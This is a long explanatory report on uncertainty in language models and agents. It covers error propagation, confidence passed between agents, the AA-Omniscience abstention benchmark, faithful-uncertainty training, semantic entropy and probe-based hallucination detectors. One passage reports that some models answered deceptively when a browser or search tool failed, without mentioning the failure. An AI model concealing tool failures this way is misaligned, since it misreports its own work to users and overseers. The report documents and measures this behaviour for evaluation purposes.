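Each run raises about 0.7 flags on average, and roughly two in three are false alarms. About half of all runs (53%) raise at least one flag. This seems reasonable if checking a flag takes a minute, but not if it takes an hour. Even a run without flags has only a 76% chance of being entirely right.

Real errors are seldom independent, and their effect depends on how they are related. For example, some tasks are harder than others. Suppose each step of a ten-step run is right 99% of the time in half of the runs and 91% of the time in the other half. The average is still 95%, but 64.7% of runs succeed, compared with 59.9% if every step had the same 95% chance of being right, because more of the errors fall in runs that would have failed anyway. If all the errors fell in 5% of the runs, 95% of runs would succeed.

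Errors can also cause further errors. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) identifies this as a main difference between agents and chatbots that answer a single question, because an agent builds on its own earlier output. If the 95% applies only to steps whose inputs are all correct, the share of perfect runs is still 59.9%, since one error spoils a run. But the failed runs contain more errors, and whoever repairs them has to trace those errors back to the earliest one.

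A second checker helps least when it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose two checkers each catch half of the errors. If their misses are independent, together they catch three quarters, and 88% of runs succeed. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second checker adds nothing, and the success rate stays at 77.6%. Two copies of the same model are probably closer to the second case. Even models from different companies share some errors, as the 104 package names show.

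### Doubt that disappears between agents

The calculation assumes that someone acts on the flags. But a model may receive a clear warning and leave it out of its answer. OpenAI tests this by asking questions that require a web browser and making every call to the browser return an error. Unlike in the missing-image test, the model receives a warning, in the form programmers normally use.

In the GPT-5 report, o3 gave a deceptive response in 61% of these cases and gpt-5-thinking in 11%. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each did so in about 9%. So GPT-5.2 handled an explicit error much better than a missing image.

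OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test in which the search tool is unavailable, and reports how often the model's final message fails to mention this. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra and, on a slightly updated version of the test, nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol. These ratios show a large improvement but not how common the failure still is. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions its products use to discourage such behaviour, so failures should be less common in those products than in the test.

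A system can more easily miss doubt about a result when the result comes from another model, because it usually arrives without an error code. Suppose one agent reads a patient's notes and fills in a drug-name field. It may have rated one name as almost certain, or it may have rated two similar names as plausible. Either way, the field contains one name, so the agent that checks for drug interactions can't tell the difference.

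In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this confidence laundering. They argue that the format of a handoff leaves out the first agent's doubt and also makes the result look already validated, because it arrives as a complete entry in a structured form. The receiving agent can still examine the entry and estimate its risk, but it can't recover the alternatives that the first agent considered.

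One experiment compared how overconfident the receiving model was with and without a signal of the first model's uncertainty. The signal reduced overconfidence in every model tested, so receiving models do respond to it when they get it.

Another experiment compared ways of passing a model's uncertainty to another agent. A small model, Qwen-1.5B, answered each HotpotQA question several times, and the researchers measured its uncertainty by how much the meaning of the answers varied. They then tried to recover that uncertainty from the answer alone, a confidence score, a description in words, and the model's internal activity. The internal activity worked best. HotpotQA's own difficulty labels predicted the model's uncertainty poorly, so the receiving agent can't assume that hard questions produce uncertain answers.

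This supports the claim that a single number loses information, but it is limited evidence for passing internal activity between agents. The experiment used one small model and tested how well the signal predicted disagreement among answers, not how well it predicted errors. Recovering the uncertainty is also easier than making another agent respond to it sensibly. The method needs access to the model's internals, which companies selling closed models generally don't provide.

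A confidence field is a more practical option, and Shi and colleagues accept that it can be enough when the risk is simple. It passes the doubt to the next program, where ordinary software can apply a cut-off. The number still has to be informative. If it is nearly always "9 out of 10", the next agent can't use it to decide which outputs to trust.

The number also doesn't indicate what is wrong. The agent should ask a question if the user's request was ambiguous, but search again if it found too little. Shi and colleagues therefore want handoffs to include the kind of doubt as well as its degree. They also want tests to measure whether the receiving agent wrongly accepts doubtful results and whether it recovers from them. Most current benchmarks measure only whether the agent completed the task, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*.

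A field for evidence can avoid relying on the model's judgement of itself. Hetzscholdt's essay suggests that systems report what they actually read and that answers quote their source. Ordinary software can then compare the quotation with the document. If the document never arrived, the comparison fails and the program gets the error it should have received at the start. The check won't catch a real quotation that the model has misread or that doesn't support the answer.

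## Abstaining more or guessing more: Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra

The number of false answers that reach a reader or another program depends partly on what a model does when it is unsure. In September 2026, two leading models got almost the same score on a test of factual reliability, although they differed greatly in how they responded when unsure. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon gave very few wrong answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave more right answers than Argon, but also more than twice as many wrong ones.

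### How AA-Omniscience scores an answer

The test, AA-Omniscience, comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or removed ambiguous ones. It also tried the questions on models from several companies to make sure they were hard enough. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

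The models answer without web search. Their instructions are to answer only if they are confident, and to abstain rather than give a wrong answer. Another model grades each response. For the coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it isn't precise enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. If a model replies that it isn't certain of the value, the response counts as not attempted.

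If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the test reports three figures:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} \qquad \text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The net score uses an error penalty of $L$ = 1, so a wrong answer cancels a right one. A model that always abstained would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were more accurate, at 39% each against 36% for Claude 4.1 Opus, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%.

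The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines. It leaves out right answers, so it can be high for a model that rarely makes mistakes, and it is easy to misread as the chance that an answer is wrong. If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 5 wrong and declines 5, its hallucination rate is 50%, though about 5% of its answers are wrong. A model that gets 20 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 60 has a lower rate, 25%, even though half of its answers are wrong.

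### The same score from different answers

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the accuracy, hallucination rate and net score of both models. The other rows in the table can be calculated from the accuracy and hallucination rate.

| | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 63% |
| Hallucination rate | 15% | 51% |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions | 7.5 | 18.9 |
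| Abstentions and partial answers per 100 questions | 42.5 | 18.1 |
| Net score | 42 | 43 |

Leaving out partial answers, 87% of Argon's answers were right, compared with 77% of Astra's.

Astra guessed more than Argon but much less than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Sol had a hallucination rate of 92%, and its accuracy was four points lower than Astra's. That is about 59 right answers and 38 wrong ones per 100 questions. Astra gave about 19 fewer wrong answers, four more right answers and 15 more abstentions or partial answers. Argon's accuracy was five points below that of its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so abstaining may have reduced its number of right answers.

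Whether Argon or Astra is better for a given use depends on how harmful an error would be. The table shows the same responses rescored with three error penalties, using the threshold formula from the birthday example.

| Error penalty $L$ | Threshold $t$ | Argon's score | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50.0 | 63.0 |
| 1 | 50% | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 3 | 75% | 27.5 | 6.4 |

The two scores are equal when

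$$50 - 7.5L = 63 - 18.9L, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad L \approx 1.1$$

Argon is the better choice when a wrong answer does more harm than about 1.1 right answers do good. Someone who checks every answer before using it may prefer Astra, since a wrong answer only wastes the time spent checking. Argon is the better choice for someone who needs to know the weight limit of a lift and can't check the answer.

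The rescoring assumes that the models would have given the same answers under a different penalty. The prompt gave them no scoring numbers, and including some might have made either model more or less cautious.

The results also don't show that Argon is better at recognising its own errors. To match Argon's figures, Astra would have to withhold about 24 answers per 100 questions, including 11 wrong ones. This means 47% of the withheld answers would be wrong, compared with 23% of all Astra's answers. Astra's least certain answers would therefore need to be wrong about twice as often as average, and even a moderately informative confidence score could make that possible. A developer with access to such a score might be able to make Astra behave like Argon by withholding answers that score below a cut-off.

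### The newest scores

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 of the test, which has 3,000 questions. The update removed questions that had become too easy or were in the public set, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. Most models score lower on version 1.1 because the easy questions are gone, so scores on it can't be compared with those from September.

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy in that ranking, at 68%, but its net score implies that it also answered about 22% incorrectly.

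Argon's hallucination rate on version 1.1 is 4%, down from 15%. The change in questions may explain much of this drop. Scores from 2025 are even harder to compare, because Artificial Analysis (2026) also switched to a different grading model in August.

Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had overtaken Fable 5.1 on accuracy by 17 November, ranking first and second respectively, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A high rank for accuracy is a poor guide to how many wrong answers a model gives, as Fable 5.1's results show.

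Training on published questions doesn't seem to have distorted the results. Across 86 models, net scores on public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average.

AA-Omniscience also counts toward a more prominent ranking, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10% in the index, and avoiding hallucination has a weight of 5%. A model with Argon's September figures would gain about 0.085 index points by replacing one abstention in 100 questions with a right answer, and lose 0.10 by replacing it with a wrong one. Guessing therefore raises its expected index score only when the chance of being right is above about 54%. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues wanted from headline evaluations, although AA-Omniscience is only a small part of the index.

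### Whether models can tell which answers are wrong

Argon and Carbon give few wrong answers, but they leave many questions unanswered. Yona and colleagues argue that this trade-off is hard to avoid. In their view, models have become more factual mainly by learning more facts, not by getting better at recognising which facts they don't know. They conjecture that models may be unable to perfectly separate their right answers from their wrong ones.

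Their main evidence is the AUROC of existing confidence measures, which is how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. In the studies they reviewed, the AUROC was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies.

To show what such values mean, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong. They drew a confidence score for each answer from one of two overlapping distributions, with higher scores more common for right answers. They then adjusted the scores to be almost perfectly calibrated, so that poor calibration could not explain the result. The AUROC was 0.71.

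They withheld every answer below a cut-off and raised the cut-off until only 5% of all questions had a wrong answer. This also withheld 52% of the right answers. Without the cut-off, a user who asked 100 questions would receive 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones. With it, the user would receive 36 right answers, 5 wrong ones and 59 abstentions.

With an AUROC of 0.85, reaching the same target would still mean losing about 28% of the right answers. The loss falls below 5% only when AUROC reaches about 0.95, which Yona and colleagues say is far above the AUROC of any method reported for questions that depend on knowledge.

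They also cite failures of more direct methods. Classifiers that look for signs of truth in a model's internal activity often do poorly on new kinds of questions. Training models to confess deliberate rule-breaking didn't carry over to hallucinations. On SimpleQA Verified, most leading models answered nearly every question and made many errors, while the models with few errors refused many. No model combined high accuracy with few errors and few refusals.

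These results fit the conjecture but don't establish a permanent limit. A classifier may fail because researchers trained it badly, and a developer may choose to have a model answer nearly everything even if the model could identify many of its errors.

Carbon is a useful test because it combines fairly high accuracy with few wrong answers, which more knowledge alone can't explain. Out of every 100 questions, it failed to give a fully correct answer to about 41, but gave a wrong answer to only 5 of those. It must therefore have declined most of the other 36 or so and partially answered some. The important number is how many right answers it gave up by declining, which depends on how often it would have been right if it had answered.

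The table shows the result for three assumed success rates. Partial answers count as abstentions. Because each AUROC is estimated from a single cut-off, the estimate also assumes that confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones.

| Assumed success rate on declined questions | Right answers lost by declining | Wrong answers avoided | Estimated AUROC |
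|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 88% | 0.97 |
| 25% | 14% | 86% | 0.94 |
| 50% | 24% | 80% | 0.86 |

The middle row is a reasonable guess. It implies that Carbon would have an accuracy of about 68% if the model answered everything, the same as Fable 5.1. The last row implies 77%, well above any model in the ranking at the time. So Carbon probably separated its right and wrong answers better than the range of 0.70 to 0.85 would suggest. The same method gives a more ordinary 0.81 for GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, where Kalai and colleagues measured what happened when the model had to guess.

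This suggests that the reported range is not a ceiling, but it doesn't undermine the claim that perfect separation is out of reach. AUROC also depends on the questions. Carbon can separate its errors from its correct answers more easily when its knowledge is thorough on some topics and minimal on others than when it is partial on every question.

A proper test would have Carbon answer every question and rank its answers by confidence. Yona and colleagues want researchers to publish the curve this kind of test produces, which shows the share of right answers kept at each error rate. A method that only makes a model more cautious moves it along the same curve, while a method that helps it tell right answers from wrong ones keeps more right answers at the same error rate.

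### Answering with the right amount of doubt

A model that must either answer plainly or abstain will lose some right answers whenever it abstains to avoid wrong ones. Yona and colleagues instead propose faithful uncertainty, in which the wording of each answer matches the model's internal confidence. If a well-calibrated model is 60% confident in each of a group of answers, abstaining on all of them would discard the 60% that are right. Hedging would keep those answers available while marking the whole group, including the 40% that are wrong, as doubtful.

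To measure faithfulness, researchers first estimate how confident the model is in a claim $A$. They ask the same question $k$ more times and count how many of the new answers $A_i$ contradict the claim:

$$\text{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of } A_i \text{ that contradict } A}{k}$$

They then estimate the claim's decisiveness, $\text{dec}(A)$, which is the probability that a reader would give it based only on the wording. In practice a language model makes this judgement. The faithfulness of a response with $n$ claims is

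$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{A}\bigl|\text{dec}(A) - \text{conf}(A)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model says that someone's birthday is 3 July, and six of ten further answers give another date, so its confidence is 0.4. If the wording suggests 95% certainty, faithfulness is 1 − (0.95 − 0.4) = 0.45. If the model says "It may be 3 July, but I'm not sure" and a reader would take that to mean 40%, faithfulness is 1. Neither score depends on the person's actual birthday.

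A plain average can be misleading because a model that is highly confident in nearly all its answers can get a high score by never hedging. Researchers therefore group the answers by confidence and give every group equal weight. On this scale, a model scores 0.5 if its wording is unrelated to its confidence. Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

Developers already ask their models for something similar. OpenAI's 2025 blog post on hallucinations says that under its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. In its 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about how confident it is. But published principles don't guarantee the behaviour. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1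 each gave a wrong answer to about one AA-Omniscience question in five, even though the prompt says that abstaining is better than being wrong.

Yona and colleagues consider faithful uncertainty more achievable than eliminating errors because it doesn't require the model's answers to be true. The model only has to detect its own confidence and match its wording to that confidence. Developers can also check the match by asking the question again, without looking up the answer.

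Hedging doesn't remove the problem of poor discrimination, however. In the simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, suppose the model hedges the 59 answers it would otherwise have withheld. About 39 of them are right and 20 are wrong. The user keeps the 39 right answers but can't tell them from the 20 wrong ones without checking. That may be worthwhile for someone who can look things up, as people could in the medical experiments on hedges. Someone who can't would be left with answers that are wrong about a third of the time.

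### Knowing when to search

An agent with a search tool can search when it is uncertain instead of hedging. Yona and colleagues distinguish storing facts, which a search tool can do for the model, from deciding when to search, which the model must still do itself. A model that doesn't recognise its own uncertainty may search for facts it has already stored, or fail to search when it needs to.

Suppose that, in the September results, each model had searched instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer, and had found the right answer 90% of the time. Argon would search for about 42 questions in 100 and end up with 88 right answers. Astra would search for 18 and end up with 79. Searching for all 100 would give 90. Argon would therefore get nearly the full benefit with fewer than half the searches, even though it started with fewer right answers than Astra. The 90% is an assumption, but Argon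 would still finish ahead as long as searches succeeded more than about 53% of the time.

A model's uncertainty also matters after it searches, because if a web page contradicts its own answer, it has to choose between them. A model that accepts every result would have accepted the fake court cases that Google's AI summaries treated as real, while an overconfident one would ignore a good correction. Yona and colleagues say that current search agents lack this awareness of their own uncertainty and search too often.

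Tests that score only the final answer don't measure whether an agent can tell what it knows. An agent that searches for everything can score well without this ability, as long as the search tool works. Yona and colleagues therefore want tests to penalise needless searches and misplaced trust in sources, even when the final answer is right.

A model that searches when it is uncertain can still search badly if it lacks background knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software. A model that reads MCP as "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing. To avoid this, it must either recognise the likely meaning or be uncertain enough to look up the abbreviation first.

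In psychology, metacognition is the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on language models and describes the evidence as mixed. Some studies found behaviour that resembles metacognition, while others concluded that models are still far from making useful judgements about their own confidence. The survey also found little agreement among researchers on what the word means for a language model, with some using it for any prompt that asks a model to review its answer.

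### Training a model to judge its own confidence reports

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) tried to train faithful uncertainty directly. RLCR, described earlier, rewards stated confidence that matches whether the answer is right. The new method mainly rewards stated confidence that matches the model's internal confidence, and gives less weight to correctness, ordinary calibration and format.

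The model answers each training question several times and attaches a confidence score to every sentence. The researchers estimate its internal confidence from how well repeated answers agree, and calculate the share of sentences whose stated confidence is close enough. Call this share $F_{\text{actual}}$. The model also has to predict the share, which gives $F_{\text{predicted}}$. The accuracy of the prediction is

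$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{predicted}} - F_{\text{actual}})^2$$

If an attempt is more faithful than the average for its question, the researchers multiply its lead on that part of the reward by $1 + Z$. Suppose 80% of its confidence scores are faithful. If the model predicted 80%, $Z$ is 1 and the lead doubles, while a prediction of 20% gives a $Z$ of 0.64 and multiplies the lead by 1.64. Because the factor is never below 1, a poor prediction can't turn a faithful attempt's lead into a disadvantage.

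Liu and colleagues trained small open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families on 2,000 PopQA questions. Each model rated how well its hedges matched its internal confidence on each question, and the researchers kept the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest. The table gives averages over ten datasets, which included mathematics and science as well as factual questions. Faithfulness is measured on a refined version of the 0-to-1 scale described above. The three large commercial models received a special prompt but no training.

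| Model | Method | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.60 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Same rewards without the self-prediction | 0.77 | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.54 | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B | Same rewards without the self-prediction | 0.51 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B | Metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Prompt only | 0.70 | 78% |
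| Gemini 3 Flash | Prompt only | 0.66 | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Prompt only | 0.61 | 69% |

Liu and colleagues report that metacognitive feedback improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning. The 63% gain was for Qwen3-8B. Standard training worked for that model on PopQA, where it scored 0.75, but failed on most other datasets, with a score of only 0.20 on a test of hallucination detection. For Llama, the gain was about 9%. The main benefit of metacognitive feedback may therefore be that the skill carries over to new kinds of question. Training on three other datasets instead of PopQA gave similar results, with scores of 0.80 or 0.81 for both models.

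The choice of training questions also mattered, so the reward alone doesn't explain why accuracy held up. When the researchers picked the questions at random, Qwen3-8B still reached a faithfulness of 0.76, but its accuracy fell to 23%.

Numbers next to every sentence are awkward to read, so in a second stage another language model rewrites the answer with hedges in their place. Average faithfulness stayed at 0.83 for Qwen and fell from 0.84 to 0.82 for Llama. Human raters preferred these hedges to those from an earlier fine-tuning method at least 95% of the time for naturalness, helpfulness, variety and fit with the context. Developers can change the tone for a different audience without repeating the training.

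The results are strong evidence that training can make small models report their internal confidence more faithfully. They don't show that small models are naturally better at this than GPT-5 or Gemini, which might also improve with training. Higher faithfulness also didn't always make internal confidence a better guide to whether an answer was right. With metacognitive feedback, Llama reported its internal confidence more faithfully, but the Brier score of that confidence was 0.26, compared with 0.20 without the feedback (lower is better).

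### Objections to faithful uncertainty

Under faithful uncertainty, a model that gives the same false answer every time should state that answer plainly. Yona and colleagues call such errors honest mistakes and accept that only more knowledge can remove them. These errors are common enough to matter. Most of the confident errors that Huang and colleagues re-tested came back unchanged, and faithful uncertainty would leave those without a warning.

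A model may also learn to hedge without using its internal state. It could, for example, hedge whenever a question mentions an obscure person. This would score well on many tests, since models often get such questions wrong, but the model would also hedge on facts it could reliably recall and fail to hedge on facts about famous people that it couldn't. The familiar-name mechanism in Claude shows that a model can rely on a similar shortcut when deciding whether to answer.

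A high faithfulness score alone can't rule out imitation. To do that, researchers can artificially change the model's internal confidence and see whether its wording changes too. They can also test whether the model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model does from the same examples.

Fixed training examples make a model more likely to imitate the replies it is shown. If developers write "I don't know" as the correct reply to a question the model can answer, they train it to express unwarranted doubt. An example that is correct at first can also become wrong as training changes which questions the model can answer. Liu and colleagues reduce this problem by measuring confidence from the model's current answers, but this requires generating and comparing many answers during training.

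Others object that Yona and colleagues give up too early on using a model's internal signals to tell whether its answers are true. If models represent which claims are true, better probes could separate right answers from wrong ones, and developers wouldn't have to settle for honest reports of imperfect confidence. Some results are encouraging. The classifier that Nguyen and colleagues built from a model's internal signals was better than the model at deciding when to answer. But it mainly had to spot questions without an answer, which may be easier than spotting a false answer to an ordinary question.

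Yona and colleagues welcome this search but doubt that one signal of truth exists for every obscure fact. A model that learned a false date from a false source may represent it the same way as a true one. They argue for working on faithful uncertainty in the meantime because models already have confidence signals that they fail to express. This work would still be needed if better probes arrived, because users would have to see the probes' results.

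## Measuring uncertainty by asking the same question many times

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates when researchers asked it three times for Adam Kalai's birthday. Each reply sounded certain, but a program that compared all three could have withheld them. Semantic entropy measures this kind of disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* as a way to catch wrong answers without knowing the right one. It is a finer version of the two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues used in *Nature*.

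### How semantic entropy works

The method targets errors that change from one attempt to the next. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. They call such arbitrary errors confabulations. (Kim and colleagues use the same word for errors that persist under every rewording, which is almost the opposite.)

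The model first answers the question ten times, choosing its tokens with some randomness. Software then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group. A second language model, GPT-3.5 in the original tests, makes this judgement. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

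$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Suppose six of ten answers say 3 July, three say 15 June and one says 1 January. Then

$$\text{SE} = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

The entropy is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. It is 0 if all ten answers agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. Software can withhold or flag any answer whose entropy is above a chosen cut-off.

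This version needs only the text of the answers. The standard version weights each group by the token probabilities of its answers, but Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform similarly.

Grouping by meaning matters because a model can phrase the same fact in many ways, which makes plain entropy over word sequences too high. But the grouping can go wrong. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 in some answers and 1 October 1998 in others, the software put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

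### The original tests and newer models

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions about trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, web searches and arithmetic. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79. Plain entropy reached 0.69, and so did a classifier trained on the model's internal activity. Showing the model some marked examples and then asking whether its own answer was true reached 0.70.

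For longer texts, researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Semantic entropy again found false claims better than asking the model directly.

The models in those tests are now several generations old. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on newer models, using five extra answers per question. The table gives the average AUROC over eight sets of questions.

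| Signal | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Contradictions between sampled answers | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Token probability of "False" when asked to check the answer | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Stated confidence | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
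| Trained probe (SAPLMA) | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Semantic entropy scored lowest on three of the four models, but the change of models may not be the main reason. On mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy was at chance (0.51), while a simple measure of word overlap among the same five answers reached 0.75. The answers therefore contained a useful signal that the grouping or the entropy calculation lost.

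Other recent results are better but uneven. In *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026), semantic entropy scored from 0.56 to 0.88 across several datasets and models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. It scored higher than plain entropy on some datasets and lower on others. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on questions about tables. Semantic entropy and a simpler measure of agreement both reached about 0.75 with five answers, while the model's stated confidence scored 0.52, near chance.

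*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested 24 methods that estimate a model's uncertainty from its text alone, using four models including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. No method was best in every case. Methods that combined several signals and methods that made the model compare possible answers did well under most conditions.

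### The cost of extra answers

With ten samples, a company pays for about eleven answers instead of one, because the method also generates the answer the user sees. The company also pays for grouping the samples, in which the software compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, in both directions. That takes 18 judgements if all ten answers agree and up to 90 if they all differ. The model can write the ten answers at the same time, so the user may not wait much longer, but this doesn't reduce the cost.

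In a University of Oxford news release, Yarin Gal, the senior author of the *Nature* study, called asking repeatedly "a small price to pay" where reliability matters. That is reasonable for a question about a drug dose, but harder to justify for every chat message. Li and colleagues also found that repeated answers didn't reliably improve detection. Signals from a single answer often did as well on ordinary questions, while repeated answers were more competitive on reasoning and programming.

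### Errors that come back every time

If a model gives the same false date ten times, its semantic entropy is 0, the same as if it had given the correct date ten times. Sebastian Farquhar acknowledged this in the release: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that" (University of Oxford (2024)).

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They had four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answer trivia and science questions, and sampled 15 more answers to every question a model got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. They tested detectors separately on these errors and on errors that varied. The table averages the detectors' AUROCs over the four models and two datasets.

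| Detector | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Token probability of "True" when asked to check the answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

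We should expect semantic entropy to score below 0.5. These errors have almost no entropy by definition, while some right answers vary a little, so the right answers look less certain on average. The probes had an advantage because the researchers trained and tested them on the same type of error. A developer wouldn't usually have separate training data for errors that repeat.

As the Qwen and Llama models grew, wrong answers that varied between samples became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated sampling therefore misses a larger share of the errors in larger models.

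In long answers, one false claim can make the next look certain. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models against the web. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for those that started a run of errors, and there were nearly four times as many of the former. Chakrabarti attributes the lower entropy to the model having to continue from what it has already written. If it has named the wrong university, for example, a supervisor from that university becomes a natural next detail.

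### Cheaper signals from a single answer

Token probabilities take almost no extra computation because the model calculates them anyway. The simplest measure averages them over the answer, and it beat semantic entropy on all four models Li and colleagues tested. However, it mixes uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording.

Asking the model to check its answer avoids much of this problem. The software asks "Is this answer correct?" and reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token, without generating any more text. Xie and colleagues divide the first by the sum of the two:

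$$\text{confidence} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

If "Yes" has a probability of 30%, "No" has 10% and other tokens share the rest, the confidence is 30 / (30 + 10), or 75%. Classification tasks used a similar calculation over the possible labels. Across five open models, the average AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.81. Dividing by the sum raised the average for Gemma 3 4B from 0.54 to 0.75 but made almost no difference for GLM-4 9B.

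Probes use the network's internal activity instead of its output. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, AAAI 2026) compared probes with average token probabilities. The best general probe averaged the activity at several tokens, chosen partly by how uncertain the model was at each. Each cell gives the AUROC for token probabilities first and then for this probe.

| Model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Mathematics |
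|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar 9B | 0.60 → 0.73 | 0.77 → 0.77 | 0.76 → 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.59 → 0.76 | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.64 → 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.55 → 0.73 | 0.81 → 0.82 | 0.68 → 0.79 |

The probe helped most on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and added almost nothing on ordinary trivia. A model may assign high probability to a misconception, so token probabilities are a poor guide to whether its TruthfulQA answers are correct.

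### Detectors on unfamiliar data

A probe learns from answers that someone has marked right or wrong, and a company will rarely have marked answers to the questions its users ask next. Farquhar and colleagues found that their trained classifier got worse when the test questions differed from its training questions. Semantic entropy and plain token probabilities avoid this problem because they involve no training.

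Newer probes still lose accuracy on unfamiliar data, but by varying amounts. *TriLens* (2026) trained three detectors on each of four datasets and tested them on the other three. The average AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.85 for the best detector, from 0.83 to 0.74 for the second, and from 0.78 to 0.68 for SAPLMA, the probe that did well in Li and colleagues' comparison.

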